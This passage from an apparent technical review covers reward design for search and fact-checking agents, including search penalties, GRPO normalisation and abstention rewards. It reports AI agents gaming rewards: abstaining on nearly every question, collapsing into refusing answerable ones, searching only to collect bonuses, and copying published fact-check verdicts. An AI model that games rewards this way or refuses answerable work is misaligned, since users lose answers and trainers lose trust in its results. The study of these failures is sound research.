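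A format reward may also fail if the model rarely searches at first. Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialised in step-by-step reasoning, under the same conditions as the ordinary 7-billion-parameter base model. The reasoning model made few searches early on, so training had few successful ones to reinforce. It slowly learned to search with PPO and scored 0.344, but it collapsed with GRPO and scored 0.100.

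### Searching when memory is enough

Agents can also search too much. Each search takes time and can bring in misleading text, so an agent should arguably answer from memory when it reliably knows the fact. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Search-R1 does this. The 7-billion-parameter agent searched for every question when it was free to choose, though it answered 27.6% of the same questions correctly without searching.

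A decision to skip the search counts as correct if the model's answer from memory is right. The decision score is the F1 of these choices, which combines the share of skipped searches that were unnecessary with the share of unnecessary searches that the agent skipped. An agent that always searches scores 0.

The obvious remedy is to penalize searches. Lin and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 − 0.05 × (number of searches) for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-3B, the decision score rose from 0.1 to 47.3, but exact match fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the decision score rose from 2.1 to 53.4, but exact match fell from 40.7% to 36.2%.

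The rise in the decision score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that never searches also scores well. By the definition above, a Qwen agent that Lin and colleagues trained without any search tool would score about 36, although the published table lists its accuracy, 23.1, instead. When the agent trained with the charge skipped a search and answered from memory, it was right only 36% of the time.

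The search penalty doesn't justify the loss of accuracy either. If the original Qwen agent made two searches for each right answer, it would average 0.343 on the test questions under the new reward, while the retrained agent could average at most 0.332. The retrained agent gave up too many right answers to avoid small search penalties.

GRPO's normalisation may help explain this, since it can magnify a small search penalty, as it can Nong and colleagues' search bonus. Suppose all five rollouts for an easy question are right, two without searching and three after one search. After normalisation, the advantages are the same as in a group with two right answers and three wrong ones, so training discourages the searches as strongly as it would wrong answers. Reducing the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 would change nothing in this group. The training data probably added to the effect. Lin and colleagues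 balanced easy and hard questions, so skipping the search succeeded more often in training than in the test.

*SAAS* (2026) penalizes searches more selectively. If the model can answer a question without searching, it penalizes every search in a fully correct rollout. Otherwise, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number used by any correct rollout in the group. This usually avoids penalizing necessary searches, but if one rollout made a lucky guess after a single search, the second search in every other correct rollout would be penalized as unnecessary.

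### A bonus on each side

*Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces IKEA, a method whose reward discourages both too much searching and too little. A right answer earns a bonus that shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns a much smaller bonus if the agent searched at least once, and no bonus if it didn't. A rollout with broken formatting gets a reward of −1.

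The table compares IKEA with the earlier schemes, using invented values for IKEA: a maximum bonus of 0.3, a limit of three searches, and 0.05 for searching before a wrong answer.

| Rollout | Exact match | F1+ | Charge per search | IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no search | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Right, two searches | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, two searches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

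The charge per search gives an agent that is failing on a question no reason to try searching, while IKEA does. Huang and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of questions that the model could and couldn't answer from memory, and used the same balance in their tests. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model:

| Training | Average exact match | Searches per question |
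|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.9% | 1.64 |
| IKEA | 48.4% | 1.07 |
| IKEA, no bonus for searching when wrong | 43.2% | 0.89 |
| IKEA, neither bonus | 48.6% | 1.86 |

The last row shows that IKEA's bonuses reduced the number of searches without making the agent more accurate. The third row suggests that the small bonus for wrong answers is important, though the published average probably exaggerates the harm from removing it. That average includes a score of 0.21% on the hard questions from one dataset, where the other versions in the table scored between 20% and 27%. If that figure should be 21%, the average is 45.8%.

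In IKEA, this bonus offsets another term that discourages searching. Jin and colleagues had no such term when they rewarded good retrieval after wrong answers and accuracy fell, so their result may not contradict IKEA's use of the bonus.

The smaller IKEA agent probably did not learn when to search. It averaged 1.00 to 1.15 searches on easy questions and 1.02 to 1.21 on hard ones, so it mostly learned to search once. The 7-billion-parameter agent did adapt to difficulty. On PopQA, for example, it averaged 0.56 searches on easy questions and 1.09 on hard ones.

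*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trained an agent to search with images as well as text, reports that a reward relying only on penalties can make the agent avoid searches it needs. With another version of the reward, the agent instead searched on nearly every question just to collect a process reward.

### Deciding before searching

AdaSearch puts no price on searches. Lin and colleagues train the decision to search as a separate task:

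1. The agent practises answering each question under two prompts, one that allows searching and one that doesn't. GRPO compares rollouts only with others under the same prompt, and the reward is exact match.
2. The trained model answers each question several times from memory. If at least half of its answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise it gets "no".
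3. The agent learns to reason about whether it knows the answer and then write "yes" or "no". It earns 1 if it matches the label.

In use, the agent makes this decision first, and the software then gives it the matching prompt. The reward never penalizes a search, so the agent can't raise its reward by skipping searches that a question needs.

Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with the flat charge, with IKEA, and with a bonus of 0.5 for choosing correctly whether to search.

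| Training | Qwen 3B, exact match | Qwen 3B, decision score | Llama 3B, exact match | Llama 3B, decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| Charge per search | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 53.4 |
| Bonus for a correct decision | 34.1 | 51.3 | 36.6 | 55.8 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 47.7 | 37.5 | 57.0 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 60.6 |

AdaSearch made the best decisions about whether to search, and it made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1. It lost the least accuracy but was still about two points less accurate than always searching. Its explicit decisions are easy to inspect but unreliable, since the Qwen agent was right only 45% of the time when it decided that memory was enough.

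IKEA did worse than Search-R1 here but better in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Half of their questions were easy, and IKEA's whole advantage came from those. On the hard questions, IKEA averaged 26.5% and Search-R1 averaged 27.7%.

AdaSearch decides once, before it has seen any passages. An agent can also judge partway through whether it has found enough, but *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that training an agent to assess its own progress could make it stop too early. A penalty for relying on these assessments greatly reduced the problem, and a reward for using them productively helped further. When that reward was too small, the agent returned to shallow searching.

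AdaSearch's method of labeling which questions need a search would be risky in claim verification. It treats a right answer from memory as a sign that the model knows the fact, but a claim's label is much easier to guess than a name. If a model correctly labels the Varn Bridge claim SUPPORT in most of its attempts because the claim contains no negation, AdaSearch would record that memory is enough and train the agent to skip the search.

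## How should a wrong answer be priced against abstaining?

An exact-match reward gives an agent 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the agent's best answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by guessing whenever p is above zero, even if p is only one in a thousand.

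The obvious fix is to penalize wrong answers. *EchoSpec* trains search agents with such a penalty and shows how GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

### Agents that believe repetition

*EchoSpec* first tested existing agents on 1,114 questions that link several facts. For each question, it identified a Wikipedia passage that states the answer (the primary source). A language model then wrote a short claim giving a wrong answer, with no supporting detail, and paraphrased it up to eight times. *EchoSpec* added these copies, called echoes, to the search index and left the primary source in place.

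One question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The person is William Randolph Hearst and the year is 1887. Search-R1 searched once, got three echoes that gave 1890, and answered 1890.

Eight echoes overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers across five models without search training, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and seven agents trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models were no more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model switched to the false answer 61% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter one 63%.

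Echoes of the true answer, in the same wording, raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Search-R1 made about 1.9 searches per question with either kind of echo and 2.5 without them. It seems to stop searching as soon as a passage states an answer.

*EchoSpec* separates three agents' attempts by whether they retrieved the primary source. Eight echoes misled the agents in 25–34% of the attempts that retrieved it, about as often as a single echo did, and in 70–85% of those that did not. Echoes also made the source harder to find because they filled the top search results. The agents found it in 53–72% of attempts with one echo in the index and in 20–31% with eight. *EchoSpec* concludes that agents weigh evidence well enough once they have it, and that they go wrong by stopping the search too early.

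Stopping early can't be the whole problem, though. When Search-R1 had to search at least three times, it reached the source in 29.5% of attempts instead of 14.0%, but echoes still overturned 55.5% of its correct answers. Extra searches don't help if the agent uses them to confirm the false answer. For example, when asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, Search-R1 used its second search to look up Tim Hanseroth, the name in the echoes. It found that he writes songs for Carlile and gave his name, but the correct answer was Phil Hanseroth.

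The same audit produced the earlier finding that exact-match training nearly eliminates abstention on questions with deleted evidence. The untrained model abstained on 47% of those questions. But every model in the audit abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so most of the untrained model's abstentions had little to do with the evidence.

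### A reward with three levels of credit

*EchoSpec* trains agents on altered copies of the search index, including some with echoes and some with the primary source deleted. The reward depends on the answer and on whether the agent retrieved the source:

| Outcome | Reward | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, source retrieved | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention, source deleted | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, source not retrieved | α | 0.25 |
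| Abstention, source available | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer when the source is deleted | −λ | −0.10 |

An agent that answers from memory earns at most a quarter of the full reward. If the source is deleted, the agent receives the penalty even when the answer it remembers is correct.

Suppose the agent has retrieved the source and its answer has a probability p of being correct. On average, answering earns

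p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If the agent hasn't retrieved the source, a correct answer earns α instead of 1, and the threshold rises to λ / (α + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answer if p exceeds (source retrieved) | Answer if p exceeds (not retrieved, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
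| 1 | 50% | 80% |

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace the first of these rules to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

The right penalty depends on how easy it is to guess. A penalty of λ = 0.1 is enough to discourage wild guesses at a name. In claim verification, a random guess among the three labels would still earn 0.27 on average, and abstaining would be better only if λ exceeded 0.5. Abstention would also have to be separate from the NEI label, because a guess of NEI can be correct by luck.

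The thresholds in the table assume that the source is available. In training, about one rollout in eight had its source deleted, and an agent that hasn't found the source can't be sure that it exists. If d is the probability that it was deleted, abstaining earns d on average. With the values used in *EchoSpec*, the agent should then answer only if

p > (d + 0.1) / (0.35 × (1 − d))

When d is 12.5%, the threshold is 73%. Once d is above about 18.5%, the agent should abstain even if it is certain of its answer. An agent that often finds available sources would easily reach that point after a failed search, because the failure would be a strong sign of deletion. The reward therefore encourages much more caution than you would expect from a penalty of 0.1.

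### A bonus that doesn't affect the choice

*EchoSpec* also rewards the agent for what it retrieves. The agent gets 0.30 for retrieving the primary source and up to 0.15 more for the articles that lead to it. It gets this bonus whether it then answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains.

When the agent decides whether to answer, its searches are over and the bonus, B, is fixed. Answering earns p(1 + λ) − λ + B and abstaining earns B, so B cancels and the threshold stays the same. The bonus that Jin and colleagues tested doesn't cancel, because only wrong answers could earn it.

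Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus is meant to change which policy is best, by making it worthwhile to search for sources. It can also make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. A wrong answer after retrieving all the sources earns 0.35, while a correct answer after retrieving none earns 0.25.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

The threshold depends on λ, but standard GRPO can remove λ from training. In a group of eight rollouts where two abstain and six give wrong answers, each abstention gets a reward of 0 and each wrong answer gets −λ, leaving aside the retrieval bonus.

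1. The group mean is −6λ/8, or −0.75λ.
2. Each abstention is 0.75λ above the mean, and each wrong answer is 0.25λ below it.
3. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, times λ, which is 0.433λ.
4. Dividing by it gives an advantage of 0.75λ/0.433λ = +1.73 for each abstention and −0.25λ/0.433λ = −0.58 for each wrong answer.

The λ in the numerator cancels the λ in the denominator, so a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for any mixture of wrong answers and abstentions. With k abstentions in a group of eight, the advantage is +√((8 − k)/k) for each abstention and −√(k/(8 − k)) for each wrong answer, whatever the value of λ.

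A group with two correct answers and six wrong ones has the same advantages, +1.73 and −0.58, as a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers. On a question that the agent keeps failing, training therefore reinforces abstention as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer on another question. In *EchoSpec*, standard GRPO with λ = 0.1 raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps.

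The size of the penalty matters when a group contains all three outcomes. In a group with four correct rollouts, two abstentions and two wrong answers, an abstention's advantage is only 0.19 higher than a wrong answer's when λ = 0.1, compared with 2.31 in the group with no correct answers. Raising λ to 1 widens the gap in the mixed group to 1.21 and leaves the gap in the other group at 2.31.

Normalisation magnifies small search bonuses and search penalties in the same way. Shrinking any such term doesn't help in groups where it is the only difference between the rollouts' rewards. Such groups can be common with an abstention penalty, because an agent early in training fails many questions in every rollout.

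Two other papers reach the same result for different mixtures. Che and colleagues consider an agent that rarely answers. If one rollout in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. The agent then learns to answer when p is above 50%, as if λ were 1, which is far too cautious if the intended λ is 0.1.

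He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards. They wanted one model to follow an accuracy target written in the prompt, so they set a separate penalty for each target. Groups with three different rewards were rare and became rarer during training, which would explain why an earlier attempt with standard GRPO produced a model that ignored the target.

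### Removing the standard deviation

*EchoSpec* fixes this by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With λ = 0.1, an abstention in the first example then has an advantage of 0.075. A correct answer in a group with two correct and six wrong answers has an advantage of 0.825, eleven times as much, whereas standard GRPO gives both the same advantage.

With this change, λ controlled how often the agent abstained. As the researchers raised λ from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, abstention on questions with deleted sources rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on the ordinary index fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

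Leaving out the division also worked for accuracy targets in RLEC, a method developed by He and colleagues. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With the division restored, the model behaved almost the same at every target.

In forecasting, where agents report probabilities, *AlphaBet* (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation made those probabilities too extreme but had little effect on how often the agent's top choice was right.

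An accuracy target of 90% requires a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, and RLEC's training became unstable when it used such large penalties without scaling them down. Scaling down the rewards for high targets made training steadier, but with the strongest scaling the model stopped distinguishing between targets. RLEC therefore starts with the full penalties and gradually shrinks them.

A small reward term can also become too weak for the model to learn from. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, but GRPO without the division by the standard deviation averaged 0% over five runs. *GDPO* reached 81% by normalising each reward separately, but doing this to an abstention penalty would again cancel out the penalty's size.

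### When the agent refuses everything

Even when the size of the penalty affects training, an agent may not apply the threshold to each question separately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems without dividing by the standard deviation. The model solved 70% of the problems when it answered, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, possibly because training also improved its accuracy. At about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems in both runs, although the threshold rule would still have had it answer any problem it solved more than 90% of the time.

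Che and colleagues explain how this can happen. If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses reward on average, the first updates teach the model to abstain in general, including on questions it can answer. Once it rarely answers, it has few rollouts from which to learn that answering earns reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't make it start answering again, because that force fades at the same rate.

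In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of them right. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

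One proposal is to take the decision to abstain out of training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and the reward scores both. When someone uses the model, the software withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

These collapses happened only when answering every training question would lose reward overall. With a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, that happens only if the agent is right less than about 9% of the time, which is a good reason to start with a small penalty.

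### What EchoSpec training achieved

Before reinforcement learning, *EchoSpec* fine-tunes the agent on examples of persistent searching. A 32-billion-parameter model writes these examples using a hint that names the articles leading to the answer. The researchers then remove the hint and keep only rollouts that reach each article through information found earlier. Without this warm start, an agent might almost never search past the echoes, leaving almost no such searches for reinforcement learning to reward.

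The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Misled" is the share of previously correct answers that switched to the echoed one. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that were right on seven ordinary question-answering datasets. Results for the full method and for the warm start alone are averages of three runs, while the other trained agents had one run each.

| Training | Misled by eight echoes | Source reached, eight echoes | Abstained, source deleted | Precision |
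|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| Exact match | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| Full method | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| Warm start only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| No warm start | 69.4% | 9.4% | 32.5% | 42.4% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 29.3% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| Full credit without the source (α = 1) | 31.1% | 26.5% | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| No retrieval bonus | 29.1% | 26.2% | 40.7% | 49.7% |

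Echoes misled the fully trained agent about half as often as the untrained one. With eight echoes, the trained agent's accuracy was still only 16.7%, compared with 5.5% for the untrained agent.

The agent needed both the warm start and the reinforcement learning to resist echoes. The penalty mainly affected abstention. In the matching run with the penalty, the agent abstained on 39.6% of questions with deleted sources and had a precision of 48.4%. Removing the penalty lowered abstention by 19 percentage points and precision by 6.

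The two terms that reward evidence made little difference in the main tests. Giving answers without a source the same credit as sourced ones had a visible effect only with eight echoes of the true answer, where the agent reached the source in 26.3% of attempts instead of 31.3%. The retrieval bonus seemed to help when a 7-billion-parameter model had written the warm-start examples, as echoes then misled the agent 51.5% of the time with the bonus and 56.0% without it. The agent may already learn most of what these terms are meant to encourage from a good set of examples.

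The trained agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted sources, compared with 49.2% for the untrained model. It also abstained on 27.8% of questions with intact sources, so it was only modestly more likely to abstain when the source was missing. The same training worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, which abstained on 52.5% of questions with deleted sources and 25.0% of those with intact sources, although that was a single run.

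On the ordinary datasets, the Qwen agent answered 74% of the questions. It got fewer right overall than Search-R1 (34.9% against 38.4%), but a larger share of the answers it gave were correct. Search-R1 got 22% of the questions the Qwen agent declined right, so many of these abstentions were sensible. That rate is above the 9% threshold for an agent that has the source and below the 29% threshold for one that doesn't.

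### Paying for abstention instead

A designer can also leave wrong answers at 0 and give abstention a positive reward, r. Answering then has the higher expected reward when p > r. This is the same rule as before with r = λ/(1 + λ), so a reward of 0.05 for abstaining corresponds to a wrong-answer penalty of about 0.053.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter search agent. With the abstention reward r fixed at 0.05, an agent trained without a warm start abstained on 99.9% of questions, although it could answer 49% correctly without any abstention reward. They call this catastrophic reward hacking. Their training also normalises the reward within each group, which probably contributed, because in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as 0.9.

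Their method, AWA-RL, sets the abstention reward separately for each question. An earlier version of the agent attempts the question several times, and its success rate, p, determines the reward:

r = 1 − p^γ

The formula treats any p below 5% as 5%. The "courage" factor, γ, is between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less attractive. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. At that setting, answering is the better choice when p is above about 25%, if the success rate hasn't changed since it was estimated. The software also lowers r when the agent abstains more than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the agent abstains less than expected.

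These are averages over three datasets:

| Start | Abstention reward | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm start | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No warm start | Fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| No warm start | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Warm start | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Warm start | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Warm start | Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
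| Warm start | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

After a warm start, AWA-RL had higher accuracy and precision than a fixed abstention reward of 0.2. The batch correction may be the more important part of the method, because it can change the sign of the abstention reward r. When a group has only two outcomes, the size of r cancels but its sign still matters. If the agent abstains far too often, the correction can push r below zero, and training then favours even a wrong answer over abstaining.

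AWA-RL did poorly in the *EchoSpec* tests, where eight echoes overturned 58.6% of its correct answers and it never explicitly abstained when the source was deleted. It had trained with up to 20 turns, but the test allowed only four searches, and it tried to run a fifth in about 60% of the attempts with deleted sources. When the researchers allowed eight searches, it still abstained less than 1% of the time. It's unclear why this is so far below the rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

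*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) controls when the agent can earn the abstention reward. Saying "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if no rollout in the group is correct. In those groups the size of the reward cancels out, so the main control left is when the reward is available. It is mostly off until accuracy stops improving. After that, it stays off for questions on which the rollouts still give many different answers.

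When a 3-billion-parameter agent received a reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know", it abstained on 53.1% of questions and had an accuracy of 30.6%. Restricting the reward to groups without a correct answer reduced abstention to 35.2% and raised accuracy to 37.8%. Adding the two timing rules reduced abstention further to 16.8% and raised accuracy to 44.8%, almost the same as the 45.1% from training on correctness alone. Most of the abstentions also seem justified, since an agent trained only on correctness failed on about 75% of the questions that this agent declined.

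## Which shortcuts remain once evidence is rewarded?

An agent can cite good evidence and still reach its verdict through a shortcut. It might rely on a label that rates the source, or find a professional fact-check online and copy its verdict. A better evidence reward can't prevent all of these shortcuts, because some come from the training data or from what the search tool returns.

### Relying on the source's label

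Some fact-checking systems label each source's reliability, for example as HIGH or LOW. Su and colleagues argue that these labels should affect how confident a model is and whether it looks for more evidence, but that the verdict should depend only on the content of the evidence. The labels can be wrong or outdated, and an attacker might be able to change them.

In TrustSwap, a test by Su and colleagues, software swaps the HIGH and LOW labels on a claim's evidence but leaves the texts and source names unchanged. For both the original and swapped versions, the model gives a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a statement of whether it needs more evidence. Su and colleagues count how often the verdict changes, but only for claims where the model's confidence reached 0.7 in at least one version.

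The main setting uses 984 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers investigated. The prompt in this setting includes an explanation of the labels but no advice. Five other settings vary the dataset, the prompt or both.

| Model | Verdicts changed, main setting | Switches between SUPPORT and REFUTE | Highest rate in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
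| Qwen3-4B, after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | 22.6% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 50.0% |

One claim said that ICE, the US immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. The trained 4-billion-parameter model answered SUPPORT with 0.95 confidence when the evidence was labelled HIGH, and NEI (not enough information) with 0.3 to 0.5 confidence when it was labelled LOW. For a claim about social distancing at a funeral, raising the label on one Facebook passage switched the model's verdict from SUPPORT to REFUTE, with 0.95 confidence both times.

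Most of the changes were to or from NEI, and these are not clearly mistakes. A careful fact-checker might also withhold a verdict after learning that every source was unreliable. Switches between SUPPORT and REFUTE are much harder to defend, but they made up only 2.6 of Veri-R1's 20.3 points.

Veri-R1's 50% rate calls for similar caution. It was measured on CONFACT, a dataset of claims whose sources often conflict, using a prompt with mixed instructions. Under that prompt, the model should not let labels change its verdict, but it should request more searching instead of committing to a verdict when only low-trust evidence is available. With the neutral prompt, the rate on the same dataset was 34.6%.

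Su and colleagues also ran Veri-R1 with their own prompt format instead of the one it was trained on. They say the results show that the shortcut exists, not how the agent would perform in normal use. The comparison also leaves out the model Veri-R1 was trained from, so Veri-R1's training may not be the cause of the shortcut.

The Qwen3 models give a cleaner test of training. Their GRPO reward, described earlier, had no term for trust. Training raised the rate of changed verdicts in all six settings at 8 billion parameters, but at 4 billion the effect was small and its direction varied.

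In the main setting, the larger model's increase came entirely from changes to or from NEI, which rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. Switches between SUPPORT and REFUTE became rarer. A designer who accepts abstention when trust is low could therefore argue that training improved the model.

The training data is part of the cause. Every training claim with a LOW source had the label REFUTE, so the model could earn label reward by treating LOW as a sign of falsehood. But this habit should have produced more switches from SUPPORT to REFUTE, so it can't be the whole explanation. The reward also didn't discourage the model from using the source labels, because its evidence term depends only on which passages the model cites.

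### Changing the data instead of the reward

Su and colleagues first tried adding terms to the reward. These rewarded the model when its confidence and search requests followed the trust labels, when its confidence matched its correctness, and when its verdict agreed with a separate model's reading of the evidence. A different addition, the consistency reward, applied when the model gave the same correct verdict under both labellings.

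Their preferred remedy, trust-swap augmentation, changes the training data and keeps the reward the same. Each training claim appears twice, once with its original trust labels and once with them swapped, and the correct verdict is the same both times. GRPO compares each rollout only with others generated from the same trust labels. If the swapped labels cause some rollouts to end in the wrong verdict, those rollouts lose the label reward.

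These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in the main setting:

| Training | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 8.92% |
| Extra reward terms for trust | 9.67% |
| The same, with a reward for abstaining on weak evidence | 8.80% |
| Consistency reward, at three weights | 8.73% to 9.71% |
| Trust-swap augmentation | 7.80% |
| Trust-swap augmentation and consistency reward | 7.32% |

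None of the reward terms had a detectable effect alone. Trust-swap augmentation cut the rate by about an eighth, and accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement carried over to a test with all the labels removed, a change the model had not seen in training. Adding the consistency reward to augmentation helped with swapped labels, but on a new test that lowered each label by one step, the model did about a point worse than with augmentation alone.

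Augmentation is still a weak remedy. Switches between SUPPORT and REFUTE stayed at 1.9%. Of 29 claims whose verdict changed in at least four of the five ordinary runs, 23 still changed in all three runs with augmentation. At 8 billion parameters, the rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, indistinguishable from no effect. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model's smaller learning rate may have weakened the training signal, but they did not test this.

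### Finding a published verdict

The open web has no complete list of gold evidence. AVeriTeC's annotators recorded questions, answers and the pages they used, but other pages may prove the same point. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims, first against small stores built from the annotators' evidence and then against full document collections. Accuracy with a single search was 17 to 29 points lower on the full collections. On AVeriTeC, the system found few of the pages the annotators had cited, so a reward based on hit rate would give it little credit even when it found good alternatives.

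Finding the evidence did not guarantee a correct answer either. With the small stores, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" (NEI) on 34 supported or refuted claims, even though it had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of these, and rules meant to reject unsupported verdicts overturned its SUPPORT or REFUTE on the other 18.

An agent can also copy a verdict that is already on the web. AVeriTeC takes its claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, which publish their verdicts online. *ClaimCheck* (2025) notes that a search without a date limit could return the same fact-check that supplied the correct label. An agent that copies this verdict would pass most of the evidence checks described earlier, because it has read the page, its answer depends on the page, and the page supports the answer. The search environment makes this shortcut possible,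 so the problem should be fixed there.

*OpenFC*, which trains an 8-billion-parameter agent on the live web, puts two filters on its search and page-reading tools:

- **A date filter** removes pages published after the claim was released, as well as pages whose publication date the software can't determine.
- **A blocklist** covers about 30 fact-checking sites, such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and any web address containing a phrase such as "/fact-check". It leaves ordinary reporting from general news sites available.

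OpenFC's blocklist is fairly short. For comparison, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the QuanTemp++ dataset, removed evidence from more than 150 fact-checking domains. The date filter should catch many of the pages that the blocklist misses, because a fact-check is normally published after the claim.

But dates are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one result contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. Some pages had changed since publication, and others had sidebars with recent headlines. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining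 NATO in 2023. OpenFC's date check could also miss pages like these.

Evidence published after a claim can inflate a fact-checker's accuracy. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model AVeriTeC claims with evidence from outside fact-checking sites. Allowing evidence that was published after the claim or had no reliable date raised accuracy by 6.3 points to 84.4%. But they found no earlier evidence for 54% of the claims, so part of the gain came from having some evidence instead of none. On the remaining claims, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight. Accuracy did not measurably improve on QuanTemp++, which has little later evidence.

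Strict filtering may also remove a lot of legitimate evidence. Lu and Setiawan could find a trustworthy publication date for only about 40% of the evidence items, and OpenFC's software may have similar trouble.

No filter can remove outcomes that the model memorised in training. When Lu and Setiawan hid the names in the claims and supplied no evidence, the Qwen model's accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the share of true claims it identified as true fell from 42% to 13%. GPT-2-XL, whose training data predates nearly all the claims, identified more of the true claims once the names were hidden. The difference suggests that the Qwen model had been recalling outcomes, although GPT-2-XL is so much weaker that the comparison is rough.

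### OpenFC's reward and results

*OpenFC* does not reward evidence. It gives 1 for a correct verdict, 0.05 for correct formatting and up to 0.15 for efficient tool use. A rollout can get the tool bonus only if it makes more than three calls (searches or page visits) and at least one rollout in its group reached the correct verdict with more than three calls. The target is the fewest calls among those correct rollouts, and the bonus halves for every two calls above it. If the target is five, a rollout with five or six calls gets the full bonus and one with seven or eight gets half.

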